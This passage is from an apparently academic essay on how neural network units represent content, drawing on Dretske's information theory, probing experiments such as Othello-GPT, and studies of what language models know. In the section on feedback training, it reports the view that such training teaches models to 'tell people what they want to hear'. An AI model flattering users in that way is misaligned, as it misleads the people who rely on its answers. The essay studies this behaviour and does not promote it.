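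Some units still look thoroughly mixed. *DUNE* (2026) describes three from the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, a second to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Web styling and conversation are hard to see as a broader category of the kind Cammarata found in small image classifiers, though three units from a small model can't refute an estimate for a model more than 100 times larger.

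### Looking at what a unit contributes

Most of the older evidence for polysemanticity came from studying what makes a unit fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what each unit contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching units off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

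One unit in Llama 3.1 fires for a prompt about password cracking and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of when the unit fires doesn't connect the two, but in both cases the unit makes the model more likely to produce "John", because the password-cracking program is called John the Ripper.

When Shone and Dunlap moved a unit's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but these units generally represented concepts related to the fact. So information can be spread over many units without each unit being an arbitrary fragment of it.

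The 1% figure covers only concepts that a unit contributes to at the same time, so a unit could still contribute to unrelated concepts in different contexts. The "John" unit also raises the question of what its firing represents. On a graded account, the firing makes both the program and the evangelist more probable. The two cases have in common the word the model is about to produce, which is a fact about the model's output and not about the subject of the text.

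### What one main job would settle

If most units do have one main job, this would largely answer the complaint about units that respond to unrelated things. It would also help us choose between ways of dividing activations into features. A network applies its nonlinear functions to each unit separately, so the division into units is part of how the network works. In the example of the coloured shapes, we would have a reason to prefer the list with "red" and "square" to the list with "red square", because the two units respond to exactly those properties.

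A lack of superposition in a transformer's MLP units would not rule it out in the residual stream, the running total that the layers read and write. Llama 3.1 has more than 450,000 MLP units, but its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. Each unit adds its contribution along its own direction, so there are about 112 directions for every dimension, and they must overlap if they are all different. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream and little or none in the units, arguing that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more. If so, the pentagon would be a poor model of the units but still a reasonable model of the vectors that pass between them.

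Even a perfect list of features would leave some of this interference. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that features which never interact in practice can still have strong weights between them, because they share the same small number of dimensions. Finding out which of these connections matter requires observing how the network behaves on inputs that actually occur.

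Having one main job does not solve the disjunction problem either. The dog unit has one main job by ordinary standards, since 95% of its firings are responses to dogs, but on the strict account its firing still carries only the information "dog or wolf". We need a reason to favour the larger group before we can call the 190 responses to dogs its job and the 10 responses to wolves mistakes. Tigges and colleagues find such reasons in how other parts of the network drive a unit and use its output, and Shone and Dunlap find them in what the unit contributes. The 2026 findings make it more plausible that units have fairly definite roles, but those roles depend on how the network uses the units as well as on the information they carry.

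## Whether carrying information is enough for content in language models

Most philosophers who apply theories of content to language models accept that a model's activations carry information about its prompt and, less directly, about the world. They disagree about what else a state needs to represent anything, and about how far its content still depends on the information it carries once that requirement is added.

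Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, say that theories of content have largely converged on two conditions. A state must reliably carry information about some feature, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. The information condition concerns the state's causes, and the use condition concerns its effects.

### The argument from probes

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: carrying information, affecting behaviour, supporting familiar patterns of reasoning, mirroring the structure of the world, and having a history of selection. For the informational condition, they state Dretske's requirement of probability 1 and mention weaker versions. They then argue that if a probe given only a system's activations can almost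 always tell whether a cat is present, the activations likely represent the cat, and at the very least carry mutual information with the presence of cats. If representing only requires carrying information, then nothing particular to language models prevents them from representing the world.

The argument starts from Dretske's condition, which requires a probability of 1, but a probe that is right almost every time establishes only the weaker condition that the activations carry mutual information. The activations do meet the strict condition for facts about the wording of the prompt, but so do those of a model with random weights. If meeting that condition were enough for content, an untrained model would represent everything about its prompt, and training would add nothing.

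It is harder to explain how a model trained only on text could have content about the world, because it never encounters the things the text describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what people write depends partly on how the world is, so text carries information about the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because testimony connects them to it. The text a language model is trained on connects it to the world in the same way.

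Dretske's Xerox principle lets information pass from the world through text to a model's activations only if every link is perfect, and people often write things that are false. The prompt "It is raining in Oslo" doesn't make rain there certain, so on the strict account it doesn't carry the information that it is raining. The activations don't either, because by the data processing inequality they can't carry more information about the weather than the prompt does. Graded accounts give a better result, since the prompt presumably makes rain more likely, and so do the activations.

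### Othello-GPT

In the experiment that these philosophers discuss most, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a grid of 64 squares, and each turns over any opposing pieces caught in a line between two of their own.

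The model, Othello-GPT, learned to continue games with legal moves. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reports a best success rate of 99.99%. When the researchers removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from the training data and tested the retrained model on ordinary games, the rate was 99.98%. Memorised games can't explain this, because many of the test games were not in the training data.

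Li's team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes with a hidden layer misclassified only about 1.7% of squares, while linear probes misclassified more than 20%. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also work well if they classify pieces by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour.

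The exact activation vector determines both colour and ownership, because it identifies the list of moves, and the moves determine the board. So neither the strict account nor mutual information gives a reason to say that the model represents one and not the other. The difference appears only when the reader is limited in what it can compute. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. This has the form of an exclusive-or, which a linear reader can't compute from its parts, and that is probably why the linear probes for colour failed.

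Goldstein and Levinstein worry that, in such experiments, a powerful probe might recover the moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board from them. The model would then carry information about the board only in the sense that a list of moves does. Li's team had a check on this because they also trained probes on a version of the model with random weights. Even probes with a hidden layer got roughly a quarter of the squares wrong, although that model's activations almost certainly identify the moves as well. The probes were evidently too weak to compute the board from the moves, so training the model had made the board much easier to extract.

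This still doesn't show that the model uses information about the board to predict moves. To test that, researchers edited the activations so that a probe would read one square differently, without changing the list of moves. According to Millière and Buckner, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the edits could make the model predict moves that were illegal in the actual game, and that its predictions fit even boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. These results are hard to explain if the activations that the probes read play no part in predicting moves.

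The board is a mathematical function of the moves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a language model can represent dogs or uranium. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, in that they permit some moves and forbid others. Millière and Buckner describe later work suggesting that the model seems to track the board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that sometimes conflict but usually produce the right answer together, rather than with a single consistent procedure. The interventions still show that the model uses the activations for a square, but if many separate rules use those activations, it is less obvious that they all use them as a sign of the same thing.

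### Information that a network carries but does not use

Networks often carry information that makes no difference to what they do. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of probing, says researchers have taken a probe's success to show the quality of a network's activations, or how readable or extractable some information is. It cautions that the implications of a probe's success are less obvious than these interpretations suggest.

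Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested whether models use the information that probes can read from them in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense did not help with the answer. Probes could still read the property from the models' sentence vectors. Much of this information came from the word vectors the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it varied randomly in the data.

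Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) used a method they called amnesic probing, in which they removed a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much removing it worsened the model's predictions.

However, it is difficult to remove one property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained a linear classifier for the property and deleted the directions it relied on. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* reports, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding objects that this technique can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from other content confounded with it. If nouns tend to occur in certain positions in a sentence, deleting the directions for "noun" may also delete information about position. A drop in performance then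 doesn't show which of the two the model was using.

Language models use some of the information they carry. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about whether a noun was singular or plural directly impaired a model's choice of verb. But the language models in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also carried information they did not use, just as the mice did not act on information in their visual cortex about fine differences in orientation.

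These experiments refute the idea that a network represents, for use in its own processing, everything that someone can decode from it. Dretske did not hold that view. On his account in *Explaining Behavior*, a state that indicates a verb's tense but has no effect on behaviour does not have the function of indicating tense.

### What else a state might need

Information can be useful, usable or actually used, and Baker and colleagues show that it can be one of these without being another. The identity of an object is useful to an animal, but the signals leaving its retina carry this information in a form that needs a lot of further processing. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain and still be useless for finding food, though it becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out. In Othello-GPT, the colour of a piece is useful for choosing a move, but only its owner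 is in a form that a linear reader can use.

Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state must carry mutual information about the feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the printing works. It represents the streets to someone who navigates by it, but not the ink, because nothing the person does with the map is related to ink. If the person could only use the map to soak up spilled milk, it wouldn't represent the streets either.

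These conditions exclude ink, but they don't exclude disjunctive contents. The dog unit carries mutual information about both "dog" and "dog or wolf", and its firing makes the network produce the label "dog". The label is reliably related to both descriptions, and the unit plays the same causal role whichever we choose. So the unit seems to meet all four conditions for both. Yetman aims to show that language models have representations and deliberately leaves open what they represent, but a theory of content has to specify this.

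Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a particular activation vector could misrepresent the property. In one of her invented examples, BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One might explain this by saying the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess that explanation, we need to know what it means for the model to be wrong about a word, rather than just to give a wrong answer.

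Millière and Buckner describe how to test such an explanation. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, and a probe reads "plural" from its activations. Researchers can then shift the activations towards "singular" without changing the other information. If the model now chooses a singular verb, this is evidence that its internal state was wrong about the subject, rather than correct but mishandled. Millière and Buckner add that the test works only if we already have a standard of correctness from some theory. For example, switching off the dog unit when the image shows a wolf changes the label from "dog" to "not dog". This corrects a mistake if the task is to find dogs, but introduces one if the task is to find dogs and wolves.

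Yetman rejects Harding's requirement about misrepresentation because people can fail with a correct representation or succeed with an incorrect one. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that gets everything else wrong. But Harding requires only that a state could be incorrect. Yetman's second map is incorrect about the smaller streets, so the example presupposes the possibility of error that Harding wants a theory to include.

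Coelho Mollo and Millière ground this possibility in history. In their view, even information that a system exploits is not enough, because exploiting a correlation doesn't settle when the state is wrong. A state must also have been selected, by evolution, learning or training, because it carried the information. The three proposals differ as follows:

| | Carries information | System uses it | Selected for carrying it | State can be wrong |
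|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yetman | Required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Harding | Required | Required | Left open | Required |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Required | Follows from selection | Required | Follows from selection |

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example of suitable selection is training on human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict these rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the language model the function of producing true statements. However, people can reward only what they believe to be true. If they share a mistaken belief about uranium, a state that tracks their belief earns more reward than one that tracks the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein say this stage of training teaches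 models to "tell people what they want to hear".

Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that a state can have a function it often fails to perform, as when prey animals react to harmless things as if they were predators. But that reaction evolved because real predators ate animals that lacked it. In training on human feedback, the facts affect the reward only through the raters' beliefs, so "true" and "what the raters believe" are both candidates for the state's content, much as "dog" and "dog or wolf" are. The facts would affect the reward more directly in training on answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

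### Does use supplement information or replace it?

Someone who thinks that content is a kind of information can accept most of these additions. On this purist view, an activation carries many pieces of information, and the model's use of it only determines which of them count as its content, so an activation can't come to represent something it never carried information about.

Whenever a system does better by using one of its states than by ignoring it, that state carries information about something that affects the system's success. If a signal is statistically independent of the state of the world, every act has the same expected payoff after the signal as before it, so no way of responding to the signal can beat always performing the best single act. In the invented example, answering "not dog" every time is right for 80% of the images, while following the dog unit is right for 98%.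 If we shuffled the unit's firings at random among the images, following it would be right only about 68% of the time.

Critics can accept this argument and reply that whatever does the selecting also fixes the content. If a language model's vectors carry every fact about the wording of the prompt and use picks out one of them, the content depends almost entirely on use. The purist's position is even weaker on the strict account, because there the dog unit's firing never carried the information "dog", so use can't have selected it. Yet "dog" is the unit's functional content if the network's task is to find dogs. A purist who wants the unit's content to be "dog" has to settle for graded information.

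The relevant information must also be information the unit carried in the past. If we move the network to a sanctuary that has wolves and no dogs, the probability of a dog is zero whether or not the unit fires, so its firing carries no information about dogs on any account that takes its probabilities from the sanctuary. We would still say that the network mistakes some wolves for dogs. The purist can appeal to the information that the unit carried during training, which explains why training kept the response. But a purist who does so has adopted most of Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, and the remaining disagreement is about emphasis. Shea holds a similar combined view, on which internal states stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in processes that serve some task.

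The critic seems to be right that information alone doesn't settle which content a state has, since it can support two candidates equally well when they differ only in what the system does with the state. But information explains why responding to the state helps the system, which use alone does not. It also guides experiments. To test whether Othello-GPT used its activations for a square, researchers first needed a hypothesis from probes about what those activations might stand for, so that they could say which change in the moves would be appropriate.

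Fiction is a harder case for the purist than any of these experiments. Baker and colleagues point out that if representations must depend statistically on something in the world, it is unclear what states involved in imagination would depend on. A language model can continue a story about a unicorn and keep track of where the unicorn is and whether it is wounded, but its activations can't carry information about a unicorn, because none has ever existed. The activations do carry information about the words of the story. The purist could say that the model represents only those words, or that it builds the content "unicorn" out of simpler contents, such as "horse" and "horn", that got their meaning from information. The second answer is more plausible, but it requires an account of how contents combine, which the idea of carrying information does not provide.

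## Knowledge as information-caused belief, and what AI systems know

Someone who guesses correctly that a coin landed heads has a belief that is true by luck, but doesn't know how the coin landed. In his 1981 book, Dretske used information to explain what the guesser lacks. He held that a person knows that s is F if and only if the information that s is F causes or sustains the person's belief that s is F.

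Dretske applied this definition only to what we learn about particular things by perceiving them. He wanted a theory that doesn't rely on reasons or justification. If a bottle of wine is in front of you in good light, you can see that it is half full without giving any reasons, and a frog or a dog might know things in the same way.

### How information can be a cause

For Dretske, information causes a belief when the features of the physical signal that carry the information cause the belief. In his example, a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. The pattern of the knocks, not their loudness or pitch, carries the information that the friend has arrived. If the pattern makes you believe that your friend is there, the information causes your belief, and you know that your friend is there. If any knock would have convinced you, and someone else could have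 been knocking, you don't know this, even though your belief is true and the sound carried the information.

The knocking may also frighten a fly and rattle the windows. Any equally loud knocking would do the same, so the information doesn't cause these effects.

In this example we could talk about the pattern without mentioning information. Dretske thought this gets much harder in more complex systems. A driver can see from many angles and in many kinds of light that the fuel is low, and the patterns of light reaching the eye may have nothing in common except the information they carry.

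The definition also has to exclude strange causal routes. Jäger mentions an objection by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who describes a signal that triggers an instrument, which then produces the belief by stimulating the brain directly. Philosophers have found it hard to specify which routes are acceptable.

### Twins, lotteries and gullible people

Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door and believe that he is home. If it could have been his twin brother Johnny, what you see doesn't carry the information that it is Jimmy, so you don't know that it is. This is true even if Johnny rarely comes home this early.

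The same reasoning covers the cases that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, in which a belief is true and justified but still isn't knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. John sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep, while a real sheep is hidden from view in the same field. He is right that there is a sheep, and he has a good reason to think so. On Dretske's account, he still doesn't know it, because the sight of the dog doesn't carry the information that there is a sheep. A person can't have the information that something is so when it is false, however good their reasons for believing it.

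In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Dretske thought you clearly can't know before the draw that yours will lose, however many tickets there are. His theory implies this, because the probability is less than 1. A harder case is someone who reads the winning number in a newspaper. Most of us would say this person now knows their ticket has lost, although newspapers probably misprint numbers more often than once in a million. Dretske could treat the absence of misprints as a channel condition, but misprints actually happen, as do the visits from children who ring the doorbell and run away.

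On this account, people who are often wrong can still know things, because a belief counts as knowledge if the relevant information caused it, even if the belief doesn't carry that information itself. A gullible man would believe you if you told him there were three elephants in your backyard, so his belief doesn't indicate that they are there. But if he believes it because he went and saw them, he knows they are there.

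Dretske (2014) uses this point in *The Case against Closure* to refine the fake-barn case. Suppose that none of the fakes are red. A driver who believes a red building is a barn because it looks like a red barn knows that it is a barn. If the colour plays no part in causing the belief, the driver doesn't know this, even though the experience carries the information. Similarly, someone who mistakes wolves for dogs can still know that a dachshund is a dog, because only dogs look like dachshunds.

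This qualifies the conclusion that nobody can know from the dog unit's firing alone that an image shows a dog. If the network had beliefs, and a dachshund's distinctive look caused it to believe that an image showed a dog, it could know this even though it mistakes some wolves for dogs.

### The dispute about closure

Knowledge is closed under known entailment if, whenever you know one thing and know that it entails another, you are in a position to know the second. Dretske denied this principle, though it sounds obvious. At the zoo, you can see that an animal is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule cleverly painted with stripes. But a painted mule would look the same, so what you see is no evidence that the animal isn't one.

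Dretske called such consequences heavyweight implications. A meter whose pointer is at 5 can likewise carry the information that a quantity is 5 units, but not the information that it isn't a faulty meter showing 5 when the quantity is really 2. He argued that if we had to know all the heavyweight implications of our beliefs, we would know almost nothing about the world, so he preferred to give up closure. His critics find this hard to accept because it allows you to know you have hands without knowing that you aren't a handless brain in a vat. Dretske agreed that this sounds absurd, but thought it could still be true.

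Jäger objected that Dretske's own theory implies closure, at least for cases like these. Let e be "this is a zebra", h "this is a painted mule", r the look of the animal, and k what you already know. Jäger's argument runs as follows:

1. The look carries the information that e, so P(e | r and k) = 1.
2. Since e entails not-h, P(not-h | r and k) = 1.
3. Dretske takes scepticism seriously, so P(not-h | k) < 1.
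4. The look therefore meets both conditions for carrying the information that not-h.

If you now infer that the animal isn't a painted mule, the look is one of the causes of that belief, so by Dretske's definition you know it. Jäger reports that Dretske agreed with the argument at the time but was fairly optimistic about repairing the theory.

Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, rejected the third step. A sceptical hypothesis can have zero probability even if we can't know that it is false, because Dretske's probabilities don't measure what anyone is in a position to know. Baumann added that k consists of ordinary facts about the world, which entail that there is a material world. The existence of a material world therefore had a probability of 1 before you looked, and no signal carries information about something that was already certain.

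For deceptions like the painted mule, Baumann's conclusion holds even if k contains very little. By Bayes' theorem,

P(h | r and k) = P(r | h and k) × P(h | k) / P(r | k)

A painted mule could look just like this, so the first factor on the right is above zero. If P(h | k) were also above zero, the animal could still be a painted mule after you looked, so looking wouldn't make it certain that the animal is a zebra. Jäger's first and third steps therefore can't both be true.

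Shackel (2006) also replied to Jäger, in *Shutting Dretske's door*. Dretske answered that Baumann and Shackel were technically right, but that their point didn't help him much against the sceptic. That seems fair, because a sceptic wants to know what entitles us to give painted mules a probability of zero, and saying that the probability was zero all along doesn't answer that. Dretske preferred to deny that one fact carries the information that another holds merely because the first entails the second. He then needs a principled way to keep the harmless cases, since he accepts that anyone who sees cookies in a jar can also see that the jar isn't empty. The dispute continues, with Floridi defending the closure of information in *Information closure and the sceptical objection*.

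### From a fact to a model's answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a certain bridge opened, and it correctly answers "1932". For now, let us assume that the model can have beliefs. Four links connect the opening of the bridge to the answer:

| Link | Does the later stage make the earlier one certain? |
|---|---|
| The opening and a writer's sentence | Only if the writer would not have written "1932" had it been false |
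| The sentence and the training corpus | Usually, because computers copy text exactly, though scanning may garble a digit |
| The corpus and the weights | Not always, because a model can come to favour a date that appears in no text about the bridge |
| The weights and the answer | Not if the model picks its words partly at random |

A user who wants to learn the date from the answer needs all four links, because for the user the answer is the signal. The model may need fewer links to know the date. If it acquired its belief during training, the signal was the text, and whether it knows the date depends on whether the text carried the information and caused the belief. Dretske regarded memory as a way of preserving knowledge that a person gained by other means, and the weights could preserve the model's knowledge in a similar way. The model could then know the date even if it sometimes gives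 the wrong one and makes things up about other bridges.

Texts that name Paris as France's capital carry the information that it was the capital when they were written, because the writers would have named another city if France had moved its capital. Given these texts, the probability that Paris was the capital then is 1, if we treat a worldwide conspiracy of writers as an irrelevant alternative. Even if every text about France names Paris, repetition alone doesn't make this information, since people can repeat a false story just as often. The texts don't carry the information that Paris is still the capital, because they were written before the model answers.

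Now suppose some texts are wrong. Five pages answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 0.97 probability of being right, and the model learns the majority answer. If the pages are independent, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.9997. If four copied the fifth, the probability is only 0.97. Neither probability is high enough for knowledge on the strict account. But some of the texts may come from a reference work that would not have stated the answer unless it were true. If the model adopted the answer because it came from such a source, it is like the driver who responds to the look of a red barn. If any confident sentence would have had the same effect, the model doesn't know. Fierro and colleagues suggest training a probe to test whether a model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training data.

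The model may instead read the fact in its prompt. If a program inserts a thermometer's reading, the activations almost certainly preserve the exact text, so what information they carry about the temperature depends on how the text got there. If the thermometer works, the text can carry the information that the room is at 19°C. If an attacker could easily have inserted the same words, the case is like that of the twins. The reading also doesn't carry the information that the thermometer is working, so the model can't use it to check the thermometer.

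*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a language model generates propositions and does not make observations, and that passing its output through a tool doesn't change this. On Dretske's account, too, a tool that measures nothing adds no information about the world. But a photocopier makes no observations either, and its copies can carry all the information in the original. Likewise, if one model's answer carries information from its training text, a second model that reads the answer can receive that information.

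### Turning the knock into an experiment

Dretske's example suggests a way to test whether information causes a model's answer. Researchers can alter the activations that carry the information and see whether the answer changes. They also need to make equally large changes that leave the information intact, because a large enough change can alter the answer whether or not it affects the information.

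In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on Google's Gemma 2 models. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found one direction that was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. The second was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

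They then asked the smaller model's chat version 100 questions about unknown names, and it sometimes declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to this direction, it declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. For comparison, they also strengthened ten randomly chosen directions.

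Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to certain attention heads that normally copy facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The "unknown" direction makes these heads attend less to the name.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed, so strengthening a direction shows more clearly what effects it can have than what it normally does, and blocking it is better evidence of its normal role. The information is also about whether the model can recall facts, not about the facts themselves. If this information causes the model to decline to answer, the model could at most know that it can't answer. "Almost exclusively" also does not meet the strict account's standard.

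Information about a name can also have the wrong effects. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated real places from invented ones such as "Norlandia". The separation was 6.9 times the average for random directions. Yet for invented places, the direction made refusal words less likely and pushed the model towards making up an answer. A researcher could therefore learn from this direction that a place was invented, even though the model did not use it to decline.

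Models also differ in how often they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people, many of them little known. Some models often replied that they didn't know the person, while others always produced a confident biography. When a model that always produces a biography gets an obscure person right, we have more reason to suspect a lucky guess.

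### Facts that models store but don't state

A model may fail to state a fact that its weights contain. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured a model's knowledge of an answer as the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scored higher. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a linear probe on its activations.

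They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. By this measure, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, but the probe scored "Volvo Buses" higher.

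Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. On Dretske's account it is at most hidden information, because it resembles the pattern of knocks that the listener ignores. It also isn't certain, since the probe's top choice was right for only 32% of the questions even when the researchers added the correct answer to the list. Their definition of perfect knowledge counts every case in which the ranking is right, whether or not the activations guaranteed it.

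Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied larger models without access to their activations, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of which asked in the reverse direction. For example, one question might ask which band first played at the Boardwalk club, and another where Oasis played their first gig.

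GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Across the models tested, intermediate reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly. In the best models, obscure facts were almost as likely to be encoded as popular ones, but much harder to recall. Models also did worse on reversed questions, but they recognised the right answer just as well when given a list.

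This test is stricter than Dretske's definition in one respect, because someone can know where Oasis first played and still fail to name the band when asked about the club. It is looser in another, because consistently right answers may come from a source that doesn't carry the information. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that some hidden knowledge may consist of facts a model could state if asked in the right way.

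### Whether models believe anything

Dretske's definition of knowledge requires belief, so anyone who denies that language models have beliefs must also deny that they know anything in his sense. *The Polite Liar* (2025) takes this view and proposes to judge a model's statements by whether the system has enough evidence for them.

States shaped by training might count as beliefs on Dretske's view, since he held that beliefs get their role through learning. But he also thought that beliefs determine behaviour together with desires and purposes, and a critic can doubt that a language model has either. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that some models might have tacit knowledge, a less demanding state than belief. The philosopher Martin Davies had earlier proposed that a neural network could have tacit knowledge without containing explicit rules.

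Fierro and colleagues show that whether a model knows something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Llama 3 answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. On a definition that requires consistent beliefs, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. On one that requires only a true belief with a sound justification, it does, because its step-by-step explanation was correct. They considered five definitions, but not Dretske's. On his, whether the model knows would depend on whether the information caused its belief, regardless of the inconsistency or the explanation.

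They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things now and 54% said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. Both groups were more likely to say that language models could know things in theory, and 55% of the computer scientists said so.

### Knowledge without certainty

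On the strict account, a model that learned a majority answer that has a 0.9997 probability of being right doesn't know that answer, although most people would rely on it. A graded theory of information might seem to help.

If we lowered the required probability to 0.999, the model would know the answer. But everyone in the lottery would also know that their own ticket would lose. Even the eventual winner would know this, unless we also required the belief to be true. With that requirement, the other 999,999 people would still know before the draw that they would lose, which is the result Dretske wanted to avoid.

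We could instead define knowledge as a true belief caused by a signal that makes the belief more probable, but this brings back Gettier's problem. If John sees a dog that looks like a sheep, and there is a sheep elsewhere in the field, then what he sees makes it more probable that the field contains a sheep. His belief that it does is true, so it would count as knowledge under this definition.

The remaining option is to let knowledge come in degrees, as Suppes did for information. We could then describe the model as very well informed about the majority answer and less well informed about one that rests on a single page. This would help a user decide how far to rely on an answer. But a lottery ticket holder would then be better informed about losing, even before the draw, than most of us are about anything we read in a newspaper. Degrees of information therefore can't explain why we say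 that the newspaper reader knows and the ticket holder doesn't.
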